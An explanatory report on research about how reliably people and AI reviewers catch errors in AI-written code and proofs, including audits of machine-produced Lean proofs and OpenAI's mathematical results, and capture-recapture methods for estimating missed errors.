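In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code meant to check the function's result. Each programmer judged ten assertions, about half of which were wrong.

One function takes two lists, `l1` and `l2`, and returns their common elements in order and without repeats. If `ret` is the result, this assertion looks reasonable:

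```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1]. But the assertion goes through every element of `l1`, including both 1s, so it compares [1] with [1, 1] and rejects the correct result.

The programmers recognized 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, accepting the other 51 percent. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, so it didn't help identify their mistakes. If one assertion in ten were wrong and people reviewed them with the same accuracy, about 7 percent of the assertions they accepted would still be wrong.

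The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models make fewer mistakes. But Kaufman and Murali chose incorrect assertions that weren't trivial, the kind reviewers still have to catch when a better model writes the code. The functions were also far shorter than most real changes. The result weakens the hope that people can safely read short specifications instead of code, because short statements can be hard to judge too.

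Spreadsheet users made similar mistakes long before AI systems wrote code. According to *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), studies found that they were far more likely to mistake a wrong value for a right one than the reverse.

In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, adding plain-English comments to some of the assertions did not improve programmers' accuracy overall. Programmers who saw a poor comment were less accurate than those who saw an exact one, but more confident (4.25 out of 5) than those who saw no comment (3.99). *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments on other AI decision aids in which explanations made people rely on the AI more, whether or not it was right. People were less likely to rely on it uncritically when they had to work on the task before seeing its answer, though this took more effort.

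In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions to code. According to the summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Labeling a revision as human or AI made no statistically supported difference.

### Knowing that an AI system wrote the code

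Reviewers say they treat AI-written changes more strictly than human-written ones. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 64.9 percent said they initially trusted AI-written changes less. In the same survey, 43.9 percent said they would block an AI-written change if they were still uncertain at the end of a review, and 19.4 percent said they would block a human-written one.

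Their behavior in experiments changes less than these answers suggest. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as AI-generated and varied which ones. Reviewers looked longer at a passage when it had the label, by as much as 60 percent for one 25-line passage, and many said they had read the labeled code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues take shorter eye jumps as a sign of closer reading, but the jumps were about the same length with and without the label.

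The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't measure how many the reviewers found. The extra time may have helped in a way that the length of eye movements doesn't show.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment at Microsoft, reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*. In late 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained two to four planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether the code's author appeared to be junior or senior, and whether the author appeared to have used AI.

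The AI label had no detectable effect on how the Microsoft engineers rated the code or its author, but they rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it seemed to come from a junior colleague. Almost all of them used AI to write code, so the finding about the label may not apply where AI is less familiar. An earlier study at a Chinese technology company, however, found a penalty for AI use, mainly among reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. Some of the Microsoft engineers also left no comments on code with planted bugs until the researchers required at least one.

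Butler and colleagues measured opinions of the code, not the share of bugs found, and they don't know how many engineers noticed the label. Still, these experiments give little reason to expect that labeling code as AI-written will make reviewers catch many more bugs.

### Review in real projects

Some developers don't read AI-written code at all. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) defines "vibe coding" as describing what you want in ordinary language and judging the result by running it. Of the software professionals surveyed in *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (2025), 26 percent said they would be comfortable deploying AI-written code without human review.

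*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of what happens inside a company. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. By the end of the study, about 90 percent of the pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

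| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only 50 percent. People reviewed more changes in total than before, and the typical reviewer handled the extra work mostly by approving changes without comment. AI-written changes also took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, even after the researchers allowed for their size.

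On GitHub, human review of AI-written code seems to have become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of the pull requests written by AI agents and accepted in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for human-written changes.

However, "human review" can mean that the developer who started the agent looked at its work. Agarwal and colleagues report that this developer was the only reviewer for 40.1 percent of agent-written changes, while 21.5 percent of human-written changes were examined only by their author. Independent review is more common for agent-written changes than for human-written ones if this developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less common if the developer counts as the author.

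Reviewers may also become less critical with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written changes on GitHub in 2025. Approvals rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over that period.

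Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload best explains this, but they can't rule out that the agents got better. Their main argument is that reviewers who approved more also commented less. That is weak evidence of careless reading, because careful readers also have less to comment on when the code is better. Their finding is compatible with the trend Agarwal and colleagues describe, since more changes can have a reviewer while each reviewer writes less.

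### Have defects increased?

The available measures don't show a clear rise in defects. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs to the changes that introduced them and found no higher risk from accepted agent-written changes than from human ones.

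These results are reassuring about sudden failures, but developers may undo only the changes whose faults they notice. Reversals also don't reveal code that works but is hard to maintain. Tracing bugs among accepted changes leaves out the bad changes that reviewers had already rejected. The evidence therefore doesn't show that people can stop reviewing.

Developers disagree about AI's effect on code review. The "3100 opinions" that Agarwal and colleagues analyzed are 1,837 Reddit discussions and 1,263 web articles, which a language model helped sort into themes. Some writers complain that review has become the bottleneck, some think AI can take it over, and others fear that developers will stop understanding their own code. The researchers used these accounts to build a theory with 67 proposed relationships. Its central claim is that whether AI makes software better or worse depends on what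 the team's members know and how they organize review.

That is a sensible hypothesis, but the study can't show that it is true. Online discussions overrepresent enthusiastic early users and companies with something to sell, and AI may have written some of the documents. The researchers present the theory as something to test.

### AI systems as reviewers

The company in He and colleagues' study used AI reviewers to fill the gap. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested how reliable such reviewers are. They used 90 changes AI agents had written to fix problems in Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed a benchmark's original tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels classified 55 as wrong. Three Claude models reviewed each change, at settings that control how much work the model does. The models could read the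 code and run their own tests.

| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort | Correct changes rejected, high effort | Average cost, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% | $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

Even the best setting let through nearly half of the wrong changes. False alarms were much rarer, peaking at 20 percent for Haiku at medium effort. When a model rejected a wrong change, it usually identified the actual defect. Shen and colleagues calculate that if one change in six is wrong, a medium-effort review by Opus raises the share of correct code among accepted changes from 83.3 to 90.9 percent. That is a useful gain for a review that costs about nine cents, but it doesn't guarantee that an accepted change is correct.

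The stricter tests may have been too strict. Opus 5.5, one of the three models under test, later judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failing test checked for behavior that the original problem report didn't require. A reviewer who accepted one of those changes may have acted reasonably. Also, two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI reviewers in this way.

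*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers adopted 16.6 percent of AI reviewers' code suggestions and 56.5 percent of human reviewers'. Developers may ignore good advice, so these rates don't measure how often the suggestions were wrong. More than 95 percent of the AI comments were about improving code or finding defects, whereas human reviewers also asked questions to understand the change and shared knowledge.

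AI suggestions also take time to check. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomized trial at Meta in 2024. Reviewers who saw AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised spent 5.5 percent longer looking at the code change. The slowdown disappeared when the company hid the fixes from reviewers by default.

### Shared blind spots

If the same model writes and reviews a program, it may misunderstand the task in the same way both times. Suppose a model gets ten functions wrong and the reviewer normally catches 80 percent of faults. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the model's mistakes, about two faulty functions should get through. But all ten could get through if the mistakes all come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares.

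Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, makes this argument and supports it with three small experiments. Each experiment used five Python functions with one planted bug in each, and each model reviewed every function five times. When the bugs were familiar programming mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, Claude found every bug every time.

The next set of bugs broke rules specific to particular professions. Claude found three of them every time and a fourth in four out of five attempts, but it never found the error in a function that estimated interest rates between two known values. The function used a straight line where the financial convention is a logarithmic scale. Halfway between 2 and 8 percent, a straight line gives 5 percent and a logarithmic scale gives 4. The code looks correct to someone who doesn't know the convention.

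The last experiment used four AI reviewers and five more specialized rules. The table shows how many times out of five each reviewer found the bug.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Boundary of the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
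| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function gave jet aircraft a reserve of 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30, which is the reverse of the correct values. Claude defended the swapped values as the official rule in all five reviews.

Detection therefore ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending largely on whether the reviewer knew the rule. But the evidence covers only fifteen bugs, because repeated reviews of one function are not new cases. Zietsman calls the results directional, not statistically significant. Such small samples can establish little. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) compared ways of using AI reviewers on eight cases, where even five wins to none would have missed the usual threshold for significance.

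Zietsman's experiments are also better evidence for missing knowledge than for shared blind spots. Someone planted the bugs, so they weren't the author model's own misunderstandings. A direct test of shared blind spots would compare how often a model catches its own family's natural mistakes with how often it catches another family's. The results suggest that a reviewer from another company can help, as Gemini did with the fuel rule, but that no choice of reviewer helps when every model lacks the same knowledge. Amazon Q, which runs on a Claude model, also missed bugs that Claude caught, so models from one family don't always miss the same bugs.

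Tests that state the rule caught all fifteen bugs. Zietsman concludes that teams should write such tests first and use AI review for what the tests can't cover. The tests had an unfair advantage because their author knew where the bugs were, but the reasoning is sound, because a reviewer who doesn't know a rule can apply it only if somebody writes it down.

### Does a person with an AI reviewer do better?

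In 2024, Tufano and colleagues had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs that contained 48 planted problems in total. Developers sometimes worked alone, sometimes started from a review by GPT-4, and sometimes from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers presented as AI-written.

Developers found more minor problems with GPT-4's review than they did alone, but they didn't find more of the serious ones. They kept 89 percent of the points in the review and mostly commented on the places it covered. Even a complete list of the problems didn't save them time, because they still had to understand each point and check it against the code.

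GPT-4 is now old, and a current model would probably produce a better list. The experiment also didn't test the model's review alone, so it can't show whether a reviewer and the model together did better than the model. The tasks were too different to settle this by comparing the 51 percent of bad assertions that Kaufman and Murali's programmers accepted with the 45 percent of wrong changes that Opus accepted.

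A well-organized pair of a person and an AI system should review code better than either alone, because the AI can review every change for a few cents and the person may know a rule that appears nowhere in the code. But Tufano and colleagues found that developers mostly looked only at the places the AI flagged, and a person who reviews this way adds little of what they know.

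## How to audit a long machine-written proof or program

An audit is a planned partial check of a proof or program, with a record of what the auditor did and did not examine. Full verification checks whether every step of a proof follows, or whether a program meets its specification on every permitted input. An audit establishes less. For example, an auditor might report that the main constant in a paper is right and that the estimates behind it still need checking. Auditors plan the check so that they don't read only the places an AI reviewer has flagged, and they keep the record so that later readers know which parts nobody has examined.

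Audits are useful even for proofs that a kernel has accepted. Somebody may still need to know whether the accompanying paper is correct, whether a published objection is sound, or which parts of the code are safe to delete.

### The order of work

Quick checks that could end the audit should come before slow ones.

1. Fix the exact version. Record the date, the version of every tool, and a checksum, which is a short code computed from a file that almost certainly changes if anything in the file does. When Artificial Wasteland rechecked its 26 Lean files under the newest release of Lean, two no longer compiled.
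2. State the claim in a sentence or two, separately from the announcement.
3. Trace what the claim depends on, including definitions, earlier theorems and libraries. For Lean, Rute suggests copying the main theorem and its definitions into the reference file for a tool such as SafeVerify, and reading that file by hand.
4. Try special cases and known counterexamples. These can refute a claim in minutes, before anyone has read the proof.
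5. Recompute key constants from their definitions. This would have exposed the rounding mistake in libcrux's specification.
6. Read closely where an error would be both likely and fatal. A new lemma that everything later rests on deserves more time than a standard calculation or a closing remark.

### A proof: the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function (a complex number s for which ζ(s) = 0) has real part 1/2, except −2, −4, −6 and so on. In a manuscript dated the day Alpöge released his Lean proof, J. L. Nielsen objected that the proof was empty. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (Schiller, 2026) describes an audit that tested this objection.

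Schiller recorded a checksum of the download and the versions of Lean and Mathlib, then compiled all 175,187 files, which took 52 hours on a 20-core machine. The main theorem was Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis and depended only on Lean's three usual axioms.

Special cases help a reader check such a statement. For example, ζ(−2) = 0 and −2 doesn't have real part 1/2, so the statement would be false without the clause that excludes −2, −4 and so on. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* applies this test clause by clause, including to the release's statements about Dirichlet L-functions, which generalize the zeta function. In two of those statements, weakening a strict inequality would include zeros with real part 0.

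An auditor can test a written version of a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis against a known counterexample. The Davenport–Heilbronn function has much the same symmetry as the zeta function, but it has zeros where the hypothesis would rule them out. An argument that used only the symmetry would also apply to this function, so it must be wrong.

Schiller traced the dependencies by listing everything the final theorem refers to, directly or indirectly. Two separately written search programs produced the same list of 1,478,219 items. Two other groups reported totals within 24 of this number.

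The close reading concerned Nielsen's objection. The archive defines one condition, which is supposed to express a geometric property, as `True`, so everything satisfies it. Nielsen concluded that the archive proves only a tautology. Schiller confirmed that the proof uses this condition but rejected the conclusion, because the final theorem has no geometric premise and a trivial intermediate fact can't invalidate the steps around it. For example, a proof that 5 = 2 + 3 is still valid if it also mentions that 2 = 2.

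Schiller also used a program to search for any step that extracts information from the trivial condition, and it found none. He tested the program on a small file in which he had planted four such steps, and it found all four. He also planted a kind of step that he expected the program to miss, and the program missed it.

Schiller's record of what he hadn't checked is as useful as the results. He hadn't run an independent kernel, had followed only one of the three constructions Nielsen criticized, and hadn't tried to rebuild the proof without the trivial condition. He also hadn't found the mathematics that makes the theorem true.

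Others had already run independent kernels. Sutherland published a table of results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the day of the release, with two checks still marked as running. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that dozens of people had compiled the archive and obtained the same exported proof. Schiller points out that two people need to compare checksums to confirm that they checked the same archive, because different archives can contain the same number of files.

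### A program: deleting code that looks unused

Lean files are also program code, and about 200 volunteers soon began to shorten Alpöge's. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that Takamatsu submitted on November 25 with help from Claude. The change deleted eight definitions and theorems, so auditing it meant checking whether anything used them.

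Takamatsu deleted eight items, but six were in use, and removing them broke five files. He had used compiled data to find uses in other files, but a text search to find uses within each file. The search skipped names that came after a dot, so it missed `V.thZero`. He submitted the change before his test build finished, and restored the six items three minutes after the project accepted it.

This audit counts how often each item is used, and the count should be zero before an item is removed. Takamatsu and colleagues recomputed the counts from compiled files for the whole project. Of 871,784 items, 454,574 had no use in any other file, and the volunteers' working rule allowed them to remove such items. But 96.5 percent of those items were used in their own file, leaving only 16,029 with no recorded use.

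Changes on this copy of the project took a median of six minutes from submission to acceptance, so a list of uses soon went out of date. Takamatsu and colleagues recommend taking the list from the version that the change will modify, then rebuilding the affected files. The rebuild is necessary because some Lean tactics can use a fact without leaving a trace of it in the finished proof.

Close reading caught a different mistake in another of Takamatsu's changes, which accidentally deleted five items from a file it wasn't supposed to touch. The file still compiled, so only someone who compared the change with its stated purpose would have noticed.

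### Estimating what the audit missed

An auditor can estimate how many errors remain by planting known ones. Suppose the auditor plants 20 errors, and a reviewer who doesn't know where they are finds 15 of them, along with 30 real errors. If the reviewer catches real errors at the same 75 percent rate, there are about 40 in total, so about 10 remain.

Planting errors works only if they are as hard to find as the real ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports an experiment with 145 errors planted in research manuscripts. One error changed a statement that the training and test data didn't overlap to say that they were the same. A careful reader can find such an error because it contradicts another passage, but can't find a missing case that way. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which AI reviewers caught wrongly inserted items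 six to seven times as often as omitted ones. An auditor should therefore plant omissions as well as false statements.

Another method estimates how many errors remain by comparing the findings of two independent reviewers. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10, or 60 percent. If that reviewer also found 60 percent of all the errors, the total would be 12/0.6 = 20. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so 4 would remain unfound.

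Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, derived the general formula. Let M be the number of errors, and let p and q be the two reviewers' chances of noticing any given one. They should find about A = Mp and B = Mq errors, with C = Mpq in common. Multiplying A by B and dividing by C gives M, so

total ≈ AB/C, and unseen ≈ (A − C)(B − C)/C.

Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from how many marked animals they catch again. According to Petersson, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software researchers adopted it in 1992. For small counts, Chapman's correction gives (A + 1)(B + 1)/(C + 1) − 1, or about 19.4 in this example. It gives a finite answer even when the reviewers find no errors in common. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*,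 compared six methods in simulated code inspections and found Chapman's best for deciding whether to inspect again. They also cite a review that found inspections catch 57 percent of defects on average.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- the reviewers work independently on the same version;
- a given reviewer is equally likely to notice any of the errors;
- every reported error is real;
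- the auditor can tell when both reviewers have reported the same error.

If reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the second assumption fails and the estimate is too low. Suppose a text has 20 easy errors, which each reviewer notices 90 percent of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each notices 10 percent of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 20 errors, and 16.4 of these are found by both. The formula then estimates a total of about 24.4 errors, with fewer than one missed by both reviewers, when the text actually has 40 and both miss 16.4. Nearly all the overlap comes from the easy errors, which makes the reviewers seem much more thorough than they are. Errors that neither reviewer can see don't affect the estimate.

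*The hazards of optimal proofreading* (Tierney, 1983) warned that a model that assumes all misprints are equally noticeable can be extremely misleading. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) likewise found that capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between reviewers' findings to estimate how many faults remain, gives estimates that are too low for software documents. Two copies of one AI model would be a particularly poor pair of reviewers.

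False alarms have the opposite effect and raise the estimate, because they lengthen one reviewer's list without adding to the overlap. Takamatsu and colleagues tested this by treating a text search and the complete compiled record as two reviewers counting uses across files. About 18 percent of the search's matches were false, and the formula's estimate was 1.22 times the true number. The usual 95 percent interval ran from 90,654 to 91,930, well above the true number of 74,660, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the formula's assumptions hold.

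Once someone has removed the false alarms, it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one doesn't show that a proof is correct, since one fatal error is enough to invalidate it. A single AI audit that finds no errors doesn't show this either. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), an AI-written mathematics paper, went through four full audits by OpenAI's Codex, and three of them found errors.

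### The audit of OpenAI's ten results

OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 each appeared as a chapter of one manuscript. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines what human reviewers had established about them by August 27. Its collection has 23 documents, 18 of which assess a particular chapter. The audit covers the August 1 manuscript and the Lean files as of August 2. It doesn't try to reconstruct all ten proofs.

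They sorted the reviewers' concerns into four categories:

- **Confirmed mathematical error.** Somebody has established a false statement, an invalid inference or a violated assumption, or has found a counterexample that others can reproduce.
- **Unresolved proof gap.** A necessary step lacks enough justification for anyone to verify it independently.
- **Expository omission.** A derivation is missing or compressed, but a reader can recover it without changing the claim. In Chapter 10, for instance, the manuscript calls an optimization "direct" without showing the steps.
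- **Verification incomplete.** The reviewer didn't check deeply enough to judge the step either way.

No confirmed error remained in a main result, but how strongly this supports the proofs varies by chapter. In Chapter 1, on packing balls in high dimensions, a reviewer recomputed the key constant, ½ log₂(2π/e) ≈ 0.6044, but said that not every estimate behind it had been rederived. In Chapter 5, the reviewers accepted the proofs and mainly questioned how much of the method was new.

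Chapter 6 is about games that players repeat n times in parallel. An early audit reported that one lemma had a condition the wrong way around. The condition in the manuscript is

(1/(n − |D|)) Σ P(W̅ᵢ | W_D) > δ,

where the sum runs over the rounds i outside a set D. Here W_D means that the players win every round in D, and the bar over Wᵢ means that they *lose* round i. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, which turned the chance of losing into the chance of winning. If players have a 90 percent chance of winning each remaining round and δ is 0.2, the real condition fails, because 0.1 is less than 0.2, but the altered one holds.

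The auditors' reasoning was plausible for the altered formula and might even have supported a counterexample to it. They withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page. This is why fixing which version is audited has to include the copy that the reviewer, or the reviewer's AI system, reads.

Chapter 8 is about Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which bounds the volume of a convex shape whose only interior grid point is its center of mass. Neither reviewer found a mistake, but one asked for major revisions because several analytic steps were too compressed to check, including some limits and the conditions for using certain positivity results. The other asked for minor revisions. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as incompletely verified and refuse to average the two recommendations. OpenAI also released a Lean proof of this result, so the doubt is about the written argument unless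 the Lean statement misstates it.

Later work provided further evidence for some chapters.

| OpenAI's result | Later work | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 3: a group that permutations of finite sets can't approximate | Fournier-Facio, and Kun and Thom, built new examples with related methods | Other mathematicians could use the idea |
| Chapter 4: counterexamples to Connes's rigidity conjecture | Zhou built a separate pair of groups | The conjecture is false even if OpenAI's construction fails |
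| Chapter 7: hardness of the closest vector problem | Song proved a stronger result | It implies OpenAI's result if the definitions match |
| Chapter 8: Ehrhart's conjecture | Liu studied which shapes reach the maximum volume | It doesn't check OpenAI's proof of the maximum |

Song's theorem is the best direct confirmation. OpenAI had shown that it is hard to find a grid point whose distance from the target is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the smallest possible, and Song raised the exponent to just under 1/8. Zhou's result confirms less of Chapter 4, because it covers only a pair of groups, while OpenAI claimed an infinite family.

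The auditors' evidence has several limits. Sienicki and Sienicki organized the reviews and wrote some of them, including the mistaken one on Chapter 6, and they used AI to help write the article. The eighteen documents did not necessarily come from eighteen independent reviewers, and Chapters 4, 6 and 9 had only one assessment each. The project published its ethics and assessment form on August 15, so earlier reports may not have followed it. Zhou and Liu's work is independent of OpenAI's project but not of its models, because both used GPT-5.6 Sol. The audit is therefore more useful as a guide to what still needs checking than as evidence that the ten results are correct. The Lean proofs are stronger evidence of that.

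### Computing budgets and expert hours

El Louadi and Kallel argue that audits will fall further behind the production of claims. The number of claims a company can produce is its budget divided by the cost of one claim. The number that experts can audit is their available hours divided by the hours one audit takes. AI keeps lowering the cost of a claim, while the supply of experts and the time an audit takes change little.

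OpenAI reported a computing cost of less than $2,000 per problem for its August results. At $2,000 each, $10 million would pay for 5,000 claims. If a field has 20 suitable experts who can each spare 50 hours a year, and judging one formal statement takes 20 hours, they can audit 50 claims a year. Doubling the computing budget would double the number of claims, but the experts could still audit only 50 a year.

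The argument is convincing for new statements in specialized fields, but the time per audit isn't fixed. Mathlib already contained a vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so the Lean community could certify a proof of 17 million lines in about a day. The number of people who can read Lean can also grow quickly. Taylor, who needed only ten hours of classes, describes a collaborator who started in March 2026 and was fluent within weeks. Both were working in their own field, though. Learning what Connes meant by his conjecture takes far longer than learning Lean, so the main limit on auditing is the number of subject specialists.

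El Louadi and Kallel accept that expert capacity may grow over decades, and base their argument on only two cases from one company. Experts need to audit only the claims that somebody wants to rely on.

### Proposed remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. El Louadi and Kallel want companies to report how many problems they tried and abandoned, how they selected them, what they spent, who reviewed the formal statements, and which definitions are their own. OpenAI's August release omitted the number of problems attempted, but its October release put it at about 4,000. Sienicki and Sienicki want each review to list the exact version checked, the reviewer's expertise, the scope of the check, any use of AI, and whatever remains unresolved. The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in 2026, also recommends that authors disclose their tools and, in a passage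 Tao quotes, supply formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate".

Auditors can't tell from a form alone whether its answers are true, but they can use honest answers to decide where to look. For example, OpenAI's files recorded the August statements as reviewed by AI agents, which suggested that a human expert still needed to review them. El Louadi and Kallel acknowledge that this record doesn't prove that no human had read the statements.

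Experts would save the most time if statements took less judgment to check. El Louadi and Kallel recommend using Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist, even if the files get longer. Where Mathlib lacks a definition, experts have to vet a new one, but every later theorem can use it.

El Louadi and Kallel also want people who check formal statements to get credit and, if possible, payment. Payment could lead existing experts to spend more hours checking, although they would have less time for their own research. Payment from journals or foundations would be safer than payment from the companies whose claims are being judged.

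AI triage would use models to decide what experts read first. Tao suggests that journals could automatically flag submissions with inadequate verification, missing attribution or incoherent writing, but doesn't think this can replace human referees. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers of research papers, gives some support for triage. The best system found 64 percent of a pooled list of critical flaws, and human reviews found 31 percent. At least 16 percent of the flaws another system raised were invalid. The detection rates exclude any flaws missing from the list, so they may be too high.

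Triage can also add to the experts' work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study of AI-written medical notes in which clinicians found errors in 6.2 percent and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4 percent. Experts would have to check every extra note the automated reviewer flagged to learn which reviewer was right. Triage is still worth using for deciding what to read first, provided experts also read a random sample of the papers it ranks last.
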